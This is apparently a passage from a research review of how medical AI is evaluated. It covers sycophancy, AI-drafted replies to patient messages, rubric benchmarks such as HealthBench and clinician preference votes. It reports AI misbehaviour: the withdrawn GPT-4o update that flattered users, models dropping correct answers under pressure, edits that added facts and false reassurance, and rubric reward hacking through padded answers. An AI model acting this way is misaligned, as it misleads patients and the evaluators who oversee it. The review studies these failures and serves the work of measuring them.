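None of these six studies measured satisfaction. The researchers wrote the users' messages or had a model write them, and the human raters only checked labels such as "safe" or "correct". The studies show that models often give up accurate answers under pressure, but not that patients prefer the resulting answers.

Some patients would probably prefer a model that agrees with their false belief. Many of Raghunath's participants preferred the chatbot that over-prescribed, but far fewer did when the other chatbot explained its advice. A model that keeps its answer and explains why might therefore satisfy many people who initially want it to agree.

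The most direct evidence comes from outside medicine. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed opinions with an ordinary chatbot or with a version altered to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. Satisfaction was lowest with the objective version, which averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version.

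Extra sycophancy didn't raise satisfaction or trust either. The ordinary version had the highest average scores for both, though people seem to have disliked the objective style. Results about opinions are also weak evidence about medical facts, because someone who enjoys having an opinion confirmed may still want to know that two tablets contain the same drug.

Researchers could test this in medicine with the MedPRESS conversations. They could show patients the last objection in a conversation, followed by one of three replies: one that gives in, one that flatly refuses, or one that acknowledges the concern and explains the safe advice. Patients would rate their satisfaction and say whether they thought the reply was correct. Comparing the ratings for the last two replies would show how much of any dissatisfaction came from the manner of the refusal.

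### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known evidence that user ratings can reward agreement comes from an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

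ChatGPT users can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For this update, OpenAI added those ratings to the signals it used to train the model, which also included whether answers were correct and safe. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

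Ratings also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and none of the pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

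This is real, though limited, evidence that a model can become more agreeable while its ratings look good. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data, and it calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs-up signal. It also gave no figures for factual accuracy, medical or otherwise, so we can't tell from its account whether the update made health answers worse.

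Users' first reactions may also differ from their later ones. OpenAI watched usage and feedback for about two days after the full release before concluding that something was wrong. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before each release, and hold back a model that behaves badly even if the users who try it like it.

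## AI-drafted replies to patients' messages

When a model drafts a reply to a message from a hospital's online patient portal, a clinician edits and sends it. Patients may like the reply for its tone and detail, but a busy clinician has to catch its errors, so its accuracy depends on how carefully the clinician checks the draft.

NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a New York health system where software drafted a reply to each of patients' incoming messages. The clinician could start from the draft, write a new reply or use the ordinary reply window. Patients have no way of knowing that a model drafted the reply they receive unless the hospital tells them.

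### What patients think of the drafts

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, had ChatGPT-4 and Stanford's in-house GPT answer 59 messages from Stanford's patient records. Six clinicians rated the models' replies and the original clinicians' replies for information quality and empathy, without knowing which ones a model had written. Thirty laypeople then rated their satisfaction, from 1 to 5, with the original replies and with those from the model and prompt that the clinicians had rated highest.

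| Specialty | Satisfaction, AI | Satisfaction, clinicians | Characters, AI | Characters, clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cardiology | 4.09 | 3.25 | 1,559 | 306 |
| Internal medicine | 3.82 | 2.94 | 1,315 | 146 |
| Endocrinology | 4.00 | 2.90 | 1,610 | 362 |
| All | 3.96 | 3.05 | 1,471 | 254 |

Laypeople clearly preferred the AI's replies in every specialty, but it is much less clear whether they agreed with the clinicians. Kim and colleagues conclude that satisfaction did not necessarily match the clinicians' ratings, because laypeople were most satisfied with the AI's cardiology replies, while clinicians gave the highest ratings for quality and empathy in endocrinology. But laypeople's satisfaction differed by only 0.09 points between those two specialties, with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.19, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A better test would be whether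 clinicians gave high ratings to the same individual replies that laypeople liked, but the researchers don't report this.

The AI's replies were almost six times as long as the clinicians'. People were more satisfied with the clinicians' longer replies than with their shorter ones, but length made no clear difference to satisfaction with the AI's. People may dislike replies of one or two lines but stop caring about length once a reply is reasonably full.

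Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, ran a larger survey at Duke University's health system. They invited 2,511 members of a patient advisory committee, and 1,455 responded. Participants read replies to three imaginary messages: a refill request, a question about a side effect, and a question about a scan that might show cancer. Either GPT-3.5 or a team of doctors wrote each reply. The researchers also varied whether the reply named a human author, an AI or nobody, independently of who had written it.

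On 5-point scales, people rated the AI's replies higher than the doctors' by 0.30 points for satisfaction, 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for how cared for they felt. They were satisfied with 85% of the AI's replies and 76% of the doctors'. Doctors had checked the AI's replies for accuracy beforehand and changed very little, so the preference probably reflects style more than any difference in correctness. However, the survey used only three replies from each, and other doctors might have written more appealing ones.

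Many other studies also find a preference for a warmer style. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a meta-analysis, found that AI had a large advantage in empathy ratings, about one standard deviation.

Naming an AI as the author lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with naming a human, and by 0.09 compared with naming nobody. Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that this drop depended on who had actually written the reply or on how serious the topic was. If the effects of actual and named authorship simply add, a reply written by an AI and labeled as such would still score about 0.17 points higher than a doctor's reply under a doctor's name. A hospital that disclosed its use of AI would therefore lose less than half of the satisfaction it gained from the AI drafts. The researchers argue that patients have a right to know where their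 information comes from, and that hospitals should not optimize for satisfaction alone.

In a follow-up survey, a third of respondents ranked "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools" first among five disclosure statements, making it the most popular. Respondents didn't rate any replies that carried this statement, so it may not preserve satisfaction any better than a blunter label. In Shekar's experiment, a similar label did not increase trust.

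Neither the Stanford nor the Duke study asked laypeople to find errors. Laypeople are poor at this, and it is the clinician's responsibility.

### What a draft does to the doctor's reply

In *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2023) tested how doctors use AI-drafted replies. They prepared 100 messages from invented cancer patients, each with a short medical history. Six oncologists in Boston each wrote 26 replies without a draft, then edited GPT-4's drafts for 26 other messages. The researchers did not tell the oncologists where the drafts came from, and the oncologists thought a person had written 31% of them.

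In 156 assessments, the oncologists considered the draft acceptable without edits 58% of the time and unlikely to do harm 82% of the time. In 11 assessments (7.1%) they thought that sending the draft unedited could cause severe harm, and in one (0.6%) that it could cause death.

The oncologists also made larger changes to the drafts they considered harmful, which is reassuring, but the same people looked for the dangers and fixed them. If an oncologist overlooked a danger, neither the harm ratings nor the edits would show it, so we can't tell from the study how many dangerous statements would have reached patients. To measure that, researchers need to know in advance which drafts contain errors.

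The drafts also changed what the oncologists told patients. The replies they wrote themselves averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts averaged 169, and the edited replies averaged 160. The edited replies contained much the same kinds of content as the drafts. They had more explanation and self-care advice than the oncologists' own replies, but were less likely to include a direct clinical action, such as prescribing a drug or ordering a test.

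The difference matters most when a patient needs to be seen quickly. Advice to come in urgently was less common in GPT-4's drafts than in the handwritten replies. The edited replies seemed to have the same fault, although the difference was significant in only one of two analyses. Harvard Medical School's summary of the study, *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, reports that the model's errors tended not to come from wrong biomedical facts. A doctor who checks a draft sentence by sentence may find nothing false in it and still miss that it should tell the patient to come in that day.

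Patients might well prefer the edited replies because they are longer and explain more. The laypeople at Stanford were least satisfied with short replies from clinicians. But a reply that gives an explanation instead of telling the patient to come in is more dangerous, even if the patient finds it more satisfying.

When two oncologists each wrote their own reply to the same patient, they barely agreed on what kinds of content to include (a kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When they edited the same AI draft, kappa rose to 0.52. Chen and colleagues suggest that this consistency could improve care. The higher agreement could also mean that both doctors accepted what the draft said and didn't add what it left out.

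### Why doctors leave drafts alone

In *Editing with AI*, a study from an Indian eye hospital by Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), nine eye surgeons answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways. They wrote answers from scratch, edited GPT-4o's drafts directly, or typed instructions telling GPT-4o how to change its draft. Two other surgeons then rated each answer for accuracy, completeness and risk of harm, without knowing how it had been produced.

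| | From scratch | Direct editing | Editing by instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts changed | not applicable | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average length of answer | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Average time per answer | 52.0 s | 27.9 s | 46.4 s |
| Average time when the draft was changed | not applicable | 50.2 s | 85.3 s |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

When the surgeons could edit the drafts directly, they left 76% of them untouched. Their colleagues rated both these answers and those edited by instruction significantly more accurate, more complete and less harmful than answers written from scratch.

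So the lightly edited drafts were no worse than the answers surgeons wrote unaided. But the unaided answers were a low standard, averaging only about 15 words. Their brevity could explain their low scores for completeness, and may also have shown the raters which answers a surgeon had typed. The researchers didn't have GPT-4o's unedited drafts rated, so we can't tell how much the editing improved them.

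Some drafts needed correcting. When a patient asked whether a needle goes into the eye during surgery, GPT-4o answered that it does not. One surgeon rewrote this to say that some steps do use needles, and another told the model to delete the sentence. A third surgeon corrected advice to eat nothing for six hours before surgery. Six hours is appropriate for a general anaesthetic, but cataract surgery usually needs only a local one, for which two hours is enough.

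The surgeons let smaller disagreements pass. One would normally tell patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but kept a draft's figure of one week because it was "not completely wrong". Sharma and colleagues call this automation bias, the habit of accepting what a machine suggests. Another surgeon worried that the drafts could gradually change how doctors think.

The timings help explain this behaviour. Surgeons who changed a draft directly took 50 seconds on average, about as long as writing an answer from scratch. They saved time only on the drafts they left unchanged. The averages imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each of these, enough to read its 60 or so words once but not to look anything up. A hospital that adopts drafts to save time therefore relies on its doctors to accept most of them unchanged, and a doctor who checks every statement thoroughly may save no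 time.

Most of the surgeons' edits shortened the answers. The surgeons removed repetition and almost every closing line that told the patient to consult a doctor. They felt that patients want short, definite answers, but the researchers didn't ask any patients. The laypeople at Stanford were more satisfied with long replies than with very short ones, so some of these cuts may have made the answers less satisfying. Removing the routine advice to see a doctor probably didn't reduce satisfaction, if these patients resemble the parents in Huang's survey, who found blanket cautions irritating.

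### Drafts in everyday use

Clinicians accept drafts much less readily in practice than in experiments. At the New York health system, 75 clinicians used 19.4% of the drafts between October 2023 and August 2024, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Changes to the prompt raised use from 12% to 20%, especially among physicians. The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered. The 19.4% presumably covers only answered messages, since otherwise nearly every reply would have started from a draft.

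*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a similar result from an earlier Stanford trial of live use by 162 clinicians. The clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average. The time they spent reading messages and writing replies did not change, but they reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion.

Clinicians' satisfaction with a tool can therefore mislead in the same way as patients' satisfaction with an answer. The Boston oncologists thought GPT-4's drafts improved their efficiency in 77% of cases, but this was an impression, not a measurement. A tool that makes tiring work feel lighter may still be worth having, even if it saves no time.

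*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that, across live pilots, clinicians rarely used AI-drafted replies and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. Clinicians saved time in some pilots but not in others.

Real messages are probably harder to answer than the ones in experiments. The cataract questions were general, so a model could answer them without information about the patient. A reply to a real patient often depends on a test result or an earlier appointment. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, used a model to sort 163 portal messages from men who had had prostate surgery, and it classified 91% as needing information from the patient's record. The experiment in India also required surgeons to work from any draft they were given, while clinicians in New York and at Stanford could ignore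 the drafts.

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much work a draft would save a clinician who wanted to send the same reply they would have written without it. They gave models real patient messages with summaries of the patients' records, then compared each draft with a clinician's own reply. They measured the share of the clinician's reply that the draft contained and the share of the draft that the clinician could keep.

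Drafts from three small open models with minimal instructions covered 26% of the clinician's reply, and the clinician could keep only 7% of the draft. Training the models on 144,000 past conversations raised the share the clinician could keep to 15%, but the drafts then covered only 16% of the clinician's reply. The models were especially poor at asking patients for more information, such as where the pain is or whether they have been taking their tablets.

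These figures make the drafts look worse than they are. A draft can be correct and useful without matching what a particular clinician would have written, and the oncologists in Boston hardly matched each other. A clinician may also accept a sentence they would never have thought to add. The figures do show that a doctor who insists on their own answer has little reason to start from a small model's draft. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), one of the team says he can't foresee portals sending replies that a clinician hasn't edited, but he expects better models to make the work quicker.

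Better models seem to help. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic medical records, with drafts from two systems that a hospital managed itself. Six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing where each draft came from.

| System | Overall quality (out of 5) | Editing effort (out of 4, lower is better) |
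| --- | --- | --- |
| Epic | 2.95 | 2.38 |
| Hospital system with GPT-4.1 | 4.27 | 1.46 |
| Hospital system with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.39 | 1.41 |

The gap is large enough that low use of drafts in some hospitals may be due more to the product they use than to the idea of AI-drafted replies. But the researchers selected the messages, asked clinicians to estimate the editing effort instead of timing it, and did not establish that the drafts were safe. If clinicians find the new drafts good enough to send unedited, they may also check them less carefully.

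### Letting the doctor supply the facts

Another approach is for the doctor to write the reply and the model to edit it. The doctor supplies the medical advice, so the model only has to improve the tone. Luo and colleagues tested this on the physicians' original replies to the 163 messages about prostate surgery. They used a simple prompt to ask the model to make each reply more empathetic while preserving its meaning and style.

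To see whether the medical content survived, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash break each reply into separate facts, such as "PSA is 4.2", and compare the versions before and after editing. It found 934 facts in the physicians' replies. When the same model did the editing, 855 of these survived, and 113 of the 1,194 facts in the edited replies were new:

$$\text{facts lost} = \frac{934-855}{934} = 8.5\% \qquad \text{facts added} = \frac{113}{1194} = 9.5\%$$

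The other models changed the content much more, even though the prompt told them to preserve the meaning.

| Model, simple prompt | Physician's facts lost | Facts in the edited reply that were new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 20.4% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.3% | 24.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.6% | 23.3% |

The automatic check sometimes counted a rewording as a loss or an addition. Two researchers reviewed the changes it had flagged in Llama's edits and confirmed 73% of the losses and 84% of the additions. If the check missed nothing, Llama's rates would fall to about 15% lost and 18% added.

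A fact added by the model may still be true. For example, one edited reply included the harmless advice that a more cushioned seat can help, which the physician hadn't mentioned. Two urologists read Llama's edits and flagged 32 of the 163 as possible fabrications or clinical inaccuracies. In 13 of these, the model had added a recommendation for follow-up, which could worry patients and lead to needless appointments. Seven contained speculation about the patient's condition and four contained clinical errors. The rest added unnecessary advice, fear or false reassurance.

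Asking for a kinder tone changed the medical content of about a fifth of replies, at least with this model, even though a doctor had already supplied the right answer.

Short replies tended to gain the largest share of new facts when edited. With Mistral, 35% of the facts in edited versions of short replies were new, compared with 12% for long ones. The models seem to have filled in brief replies as if they were incomplete. This is a problem because doctors' replies are usually brief, and brief replies presumably most need a warmer tone. With Gemini, the share of new facts was 10% or less whatever the length.

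After seeing these errors, Luo and colleagues wrote a refined prompt. It told the model not to add medical facts, diagnoses, warnings or follow-up advice, not to add false reassurance or alarm, and to keep the reply about the same length. The model was to show empathy only through tone and acknowledgement. They compared the two prompts using Gemini:

| Prompt | Physician's facts lost | Facts in the edited reply that were new |
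| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 5% | 11% |
| Refined | 1% | 7% |

The refined prompt did better, but the team made this comparison only on the 14 general questions that a model could answer without the patient's record. With about six facts per reply, each 4-point improvement amounts to three or four facts. The researchers don't report how the refined prompt affected facts in the weaker models' edits, which needed it most, or how many of its edits the urologists would have flagged.

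The rules may have made the edits less empathetic. Two models, used as judges, rated the edits more empathetic than the physicians' replies more than 90% of the time with either prompt. When they compared the two prompts directly, they usually chose the simple one. But for Gemini's edits, one judge chose the simple prompt by 65% to 28%, while the other rated most pairs a tie and chose the refined prompt slightly more often. The rules may therefore have made Gemini's edits more accurate with little loss of empathy. The judges are only a rough guide, though, because their ratings agreed only moderately well with those of the three patients who rated a sample of replies.

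Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, also had models rewrite physicians' answers, and patients consistently preferred the rewritten versions for clarity and emotional tone. The rewrites stayed close to the originals in overall meaning, scoring up to 0.93 on a similarity scale where 1 is identical. However, the researchers acknowledge that a rewrite can score well despite a wrong dose or a missing detail. They also simulated the expert assessment, so the study is better evidence that patients like the rewrites than that the rewrites are safe.

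When a model edits a doctor's reply for empathy, the doctor still has to write the reply and someone still has to check the result. But checking it should be easier than checking a draft the model wrote itself, because the doctor already knows what the reply is meant to say. Software could also highlight every change, as the system in the Indian study did when surgeons edited by giving it instructions, so that an added follow-up appointment would stand out.

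## Scoring answers with physicians' rubrics and preference votes

Developers comparing several models may have thousands of answers to grade but limited expert time, so researchers use two main methods. Physicians can write a rubric for each question in advance, which a model then applies to any number of answers. Alternatively, clinicians can ask their own questions and vote between two answers. Rubric scores don't show whether readers liked an answer, and the answer that wins a vote may still be incorrect.

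### How a criterion becomes points

The best-known medical rubrics are those in HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians to produce 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Does the Citation Matter?*. An answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

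A grading model, GPT-4.1, decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met, including penalties}}{\text{total positive points available}}$$

Penalties count only in the top line, so a bad enough answer scores below zero.

Each criterion also belongs to one of five categories, which researchers can score separately. Agnoli and colleagues did this for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 HealthBench questions and graded the 3,474 usable overviews it returned.

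| Category | Share of available points |
| --- | --- |
| Communication quality | 64.7% |
| Accuracy | 54.2% |
| Instruction following | 32.4% |
| Context awareness | 32.3% |
| Completeness | 21.6% |
| All criteria | 38.2% |

The overviews lost 89% of their missed accuracy points for leaving out correct information, so the accuracy figure doesn't mean that 46% of the content was wrong. The completeness score is low partly because the overviews averaged only 283 words, while the rubrics were meant for somewhat longer chatbot answers.

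Outright errors were less common than omissions, but the measured error rate depended on how specific the rubric's criterion was. One general criterion requires an answer to be free of factual errors, and 93.4% of the overviews it applied to met it. But when physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of overviews made such a claim. Among overviews that had passed the general check, 28% did. The grader probably finds more errors when a physician has specified what to look for.

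Chatbots have scored higher. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured 61% for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, on a sample of 500 HealthBench questions. But an average can hide unreliable answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower than average performance.

OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, which tests models on clinicians' own tasks. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) reports that the test has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria. The paper also describes MentalHealthBench, a newer test with 1,215 conversations in eleven languages, in which 39% of the criteria are penalties. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 outscored doctors on HealthBench Professional even when the doctors had unlimited time and web access (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for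 Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*).

### How good communication can outweigh a dangerous mistake

Suppose someone who forgot last night's warfarin asks whether to take two doses tonight. They should take only the usual dose, because doubling it raises the risk of bleeding. A warm answer tells them not to worry, advises taking both doses in one plain sentence, and describes the kinds of bleeding that need urgent care. A curt answer gives the right dose and the same warning signs, but in medical jargon. The rubric below is invented.

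| Criterion | Points | Warm and wrong | Curt and correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy: advises only the usual dose | +7 | 0 | +7 |
| Accuracy: recommends a double dose | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Completeness: lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Communication: gives the instruction in one clear sentence | +6 | +6 | 0 |
| Communication: avoids jargon | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Communication: responds to the patient's worry | +5 | +5 | 0 |
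| Total out of 29 | | 14 (48%) | 13 (45%) |

The warm answer wins because its 16 points for communication outweigh a 15-point deficit in accuracy. Separate scores would reveal the problem, since the warm answer scores below zero for accuracy and the curt one scores 100%. If the physicians hadn't included the penalty, the warm answer would have scored 22 points, or 76%.

Real rubrics usually give communication less weight than this. Fewer than half of the overviews that Agnoli and colleagues graded had any communication criterion. But other points that are easy to earn can have the same effect. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a study by Ismail and colleagues in which models met most low-stakes communication and administrative criteria but often left out urgent actions, such as sending a patient for emergency care.

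The same paper recommends capping the total score when an answer omits something critical to safety, so that other points can't make up for the omission. A similar cap for dangerous advice, at 20% for example, would leave the warm answer's score well below the curt one's.

### Checking the grader against doctors

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's decisions with those of physicians who had judged the same answers. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples, using a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognizing met and unmet criteria. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 when compared with the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.681 when compared with each other.

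Agreeing with doctors as much as they agree with each other is a modest standard if they often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that 94.1% of the cases in OpenAI's comparison had exactly two physicians. When the two disagreed, there was no majority to suggest which was right.

The comparison also covers only 34 general criteria shared by many conversations, not the thousands written for particular questions. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the grader, Gemma-4-31B, did about as well on the check as GPT-4.1, scoring 0.698 against 0.672 for the physicians. But it was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on question-specific criteria and stricter on the general ones. It also gave an OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort a higher score than OpenAI had reported for the same model at high effort. Two graders can therefore pass the same check and still score an answer differently,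 so HealthBench results from different graders aren't comparable.

### Errors that leave the score unchanged

Farrow and colleagues tested whether scoring with rubrics detects clinical errors. They took o3's answers and had another model insert a single error into a copy of each, such as a wrong dose or a drug the patient shouldn't take. They then graded both versions with the same rubric. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the HealthBench pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

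The table shows how often each version scored higher. LiveMedBench is a separate medical benchmark that also uses rubrics.

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Same score | Version with error scored higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

Rubrics detected some kinds of error much better than others. On HealthBench, when an original answer was paired with a version that wrongly told a patient who needed care to wait, the original scored higher in 72.8% of pairs. When the error was a wrong dose, the original scored higher in only 19.9% of pairs, and the version with the error scored higher in 11.6%. Physicians writing a rubric can predict that a model might play down chest pain, but they can't list every wrong number it might give.

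HealthBench Professional did worst, probably because it averages about two criteria per question, compared with eleven for HealthBench. GPT-5.4's lead over doctors on HealthBench Professional therefore doesn't show that it gives the right doses.

Searching for evidence can catch many of the missed errors. In 380 HealthBench pairs with tied scores, an automated fact-checker selected the planted error as a claim to check 88.7% of the time and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those cases, so it caught about 78% of the planted errors overall. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Farrow and colleagues hadn't verified those answers, so some of the flags may be false alarms and others real errors by o3.

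The wording of a criterion can also distort the score. Some criteria in HealthBench Professional award full points for "at least one of the following", so an answer that includes one item scores as well as one that includes them all. When Dixit and Hosseini split these criteria into separately scored parts, scores on the affected conversations fell by about 8 to 16 points. The ranking of six models stayed the same, so the wording seems to affect absolute scores more than comparisons between models.

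Gaps in a rubric matter more when developers train a model to score well on it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training on incomplete rubrics made answers much longer and increased the number of incorrect claims. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) reports that a medical model raised its score by writing long, repetitive answers. In response, the paper adds criteria for how much information an answer gives for its length, and a correctness check designed to cut off the whole score when an answer fails it.

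### What clinicians vote for

MedArena is a website where clinicians ask a medical question, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one, a tie or neither. The site had collected 1,571 votes on 12 models by November 2025 (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Unlike rubrics, which physicians must write in advance, votes can cover whatever clinicians need, including treatment choices, insurance letters and explanations for patients.

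Voters explained their choice in only 153 cases. About a third of these explanations concerned depth and detail, about a fifth accuracy, and about a tenth references or current guidelines. Wu and colleagues write in their abstract that clinicians mentioned clarity of presentation more often than accuracy, but in their results accuracy comes second, after depth and detail. For questions about communicating with patients, 60% of the reasons concerned presentation.

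Preferring detail can be a sound judgment, because the extra detail may be what the clinician needed. Some voters also caught serious errors. One noticed that a cited reference didn't exist, and another rejected both answers for misreading an image of brain tissue.

Many voters can't have checked the answers thoroughly. Voters spent a median of 55 seconds on each pair, while the median length was 4,386 characters for preferred answers and 3,804 for the others. Two answers of that length contain well over a thousand words, which would take about five minutes to read.

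### Adjusting the votes for style

The basic Bradley–Terry model explains votes only by the difference between two models' scores. To separate the effect of style, researchers add another term:

$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ preferred})}{P(B\text{ preferred})} = (r_A-r_B) + \beta \times (\text{difference in length or formatting})$$

Here *r* is a model's score after allowing for style, and each style feature has its own β, which measures how strongly that feature sways voters. Wu and colleagues included length, headings, lists, bold text and citations, and scaled the differences so that one unit was one standard deviation.

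Bold text had the largest effect, with a β of 0.631. If two models have equal scores but A's answer leads by one unit in bold text, the chance that a voter prefers A is

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-0.631)} = 0.65$$

Lists had a β of −0.399, so the same lead in lists lowers A's chance of being preferred from 50% to 40%. Length, headings and citations had no clear effect once the model included the other features. Preferred answers were still longer on average, perhaps because long answers tend to contain more bold text.

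The adjustment changed the ratings only slightly; the adjusted and unadjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.96. The table shows four of the ten models for which the researchers published both ratings.

| Model | Unadjusted rating | Adjusted rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1139 | 1093 |
| GPT-4o | 1119 | 1110 |
| Llama 3.1 Sonar (with web search) | 1041 | 1051 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 882 | 932 |

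The top two models swapped places, but their ratings are uncertain by roughly 30 to 50 points in each direction, so the swap could be due to chance. Claude gained 50 points and remained near the bottom. All four models are now old, so the table is more useful for illustrating the method than for judging current chatbots.

Even after the adjustment, persuasive wrong answers could still win too many votes, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

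### Whether knowing the source changes experts' ratings

MedArena hides the models' names so that a brand can't influence the vote. Experts' opinions of AI might also affect how they grade an answer. In Shekar's study, physicians who knew that a model had written the answers gave them lower accuracy marks than blinded physicians did.

Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, found no overall shift in physicians' satisfaction with AI answers between a stage where they knew the source and one where they didn't. Five physicians at an Israeli hospital first put 25 difficult questions about their patients to GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, and rated the answers knowing which tool had produced them. They later sent 25 new questions to researchers, who returned three AI answers and one human answer to each without naming the sources. The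 median rating of the AI answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90).

The comparison is weak evidence about blinding because several other things changed between the stages, including the questions. Physicians ran the searches themselves in the first stage, but in the second, researchers ran them and gave the answers a similar layout, length and style. Any of these changes could have hidden an effect of knowing the source. With so few ratings, the study could also have missed a shift of less than about half a point.

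In a study by Ben Shitrit and colleagues, blinded physicians rated human answers higher than AI answers for reliability and clarity, but not significantly higher overall. Their satisfaction with AI answers was only weakly and inconsistently linked to citation quality, even though 65% of o1's citations didn't exist. The study didn't measure whether the medical advice was correct, so the results don't show how many satisfying answers were wrong.

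### Counting the wrong answers that people like

In a made-up example, two tools answer the same 1,000 questions. Users give 5 stars to answers that satisfy them and 2 stars to the rest, and experts mark every answer correct or wrong.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfied, correct | 780 | 704 |
| Satisfied, wrong | 20 | 96 |
| Not satisfied, correct | 120 | 196 |
| Not satisfied, wrong | 80 | 4 |

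Both tools average 4.4 stars and are correct 90% of the time. But their error rates among well-rated answers differ greatly:

$$\text{Tool A: } \frac{20}{780+20} = 2.5\% \qquad \text{Tool B: } \frac{96}{704+96} = 12\%$$

With 800 satisfying answers and 100 wrong ones, this rate could be anywhere from 0% to 12.5%.

Tool A's users disliked 80 of its 100 wrong answers, so a low rating is a useful warning of an error. Tool B's users disliked only 4 of its wrong answers but 196 of its correct ones, perhaps because it often gave unwelcome advice. A developer who used low ratings to look for errors in Tool B would mostly find correct answers.

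HealthBench has no user ratings and MedArena has no expert check of accuracy, so neither has all the data needed for this table. Researchers could ask patients to rate HealthBench answers, or ask experts to check answers that won MedArena votes. Experts would need to grade only the well-rated answers to estimate the error rate among them. If they checked a random sample of 200 and found 10 wrong, the estimate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. A rubric score alone wouldn't safely replace the experts, since it could miss many wrong doses.

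### Weighting errors by harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) weighted errors by the harm they could cause, whereas a simple count would treat advice to rest for an unnecessary day the same as a fatal dose. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice. An AI tool made an error if it recommended a harmful action or left out a needed one. The study classed errors as mild, moderate or severe, and counted an error as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed.

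Individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the models' severe errors, although the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it.

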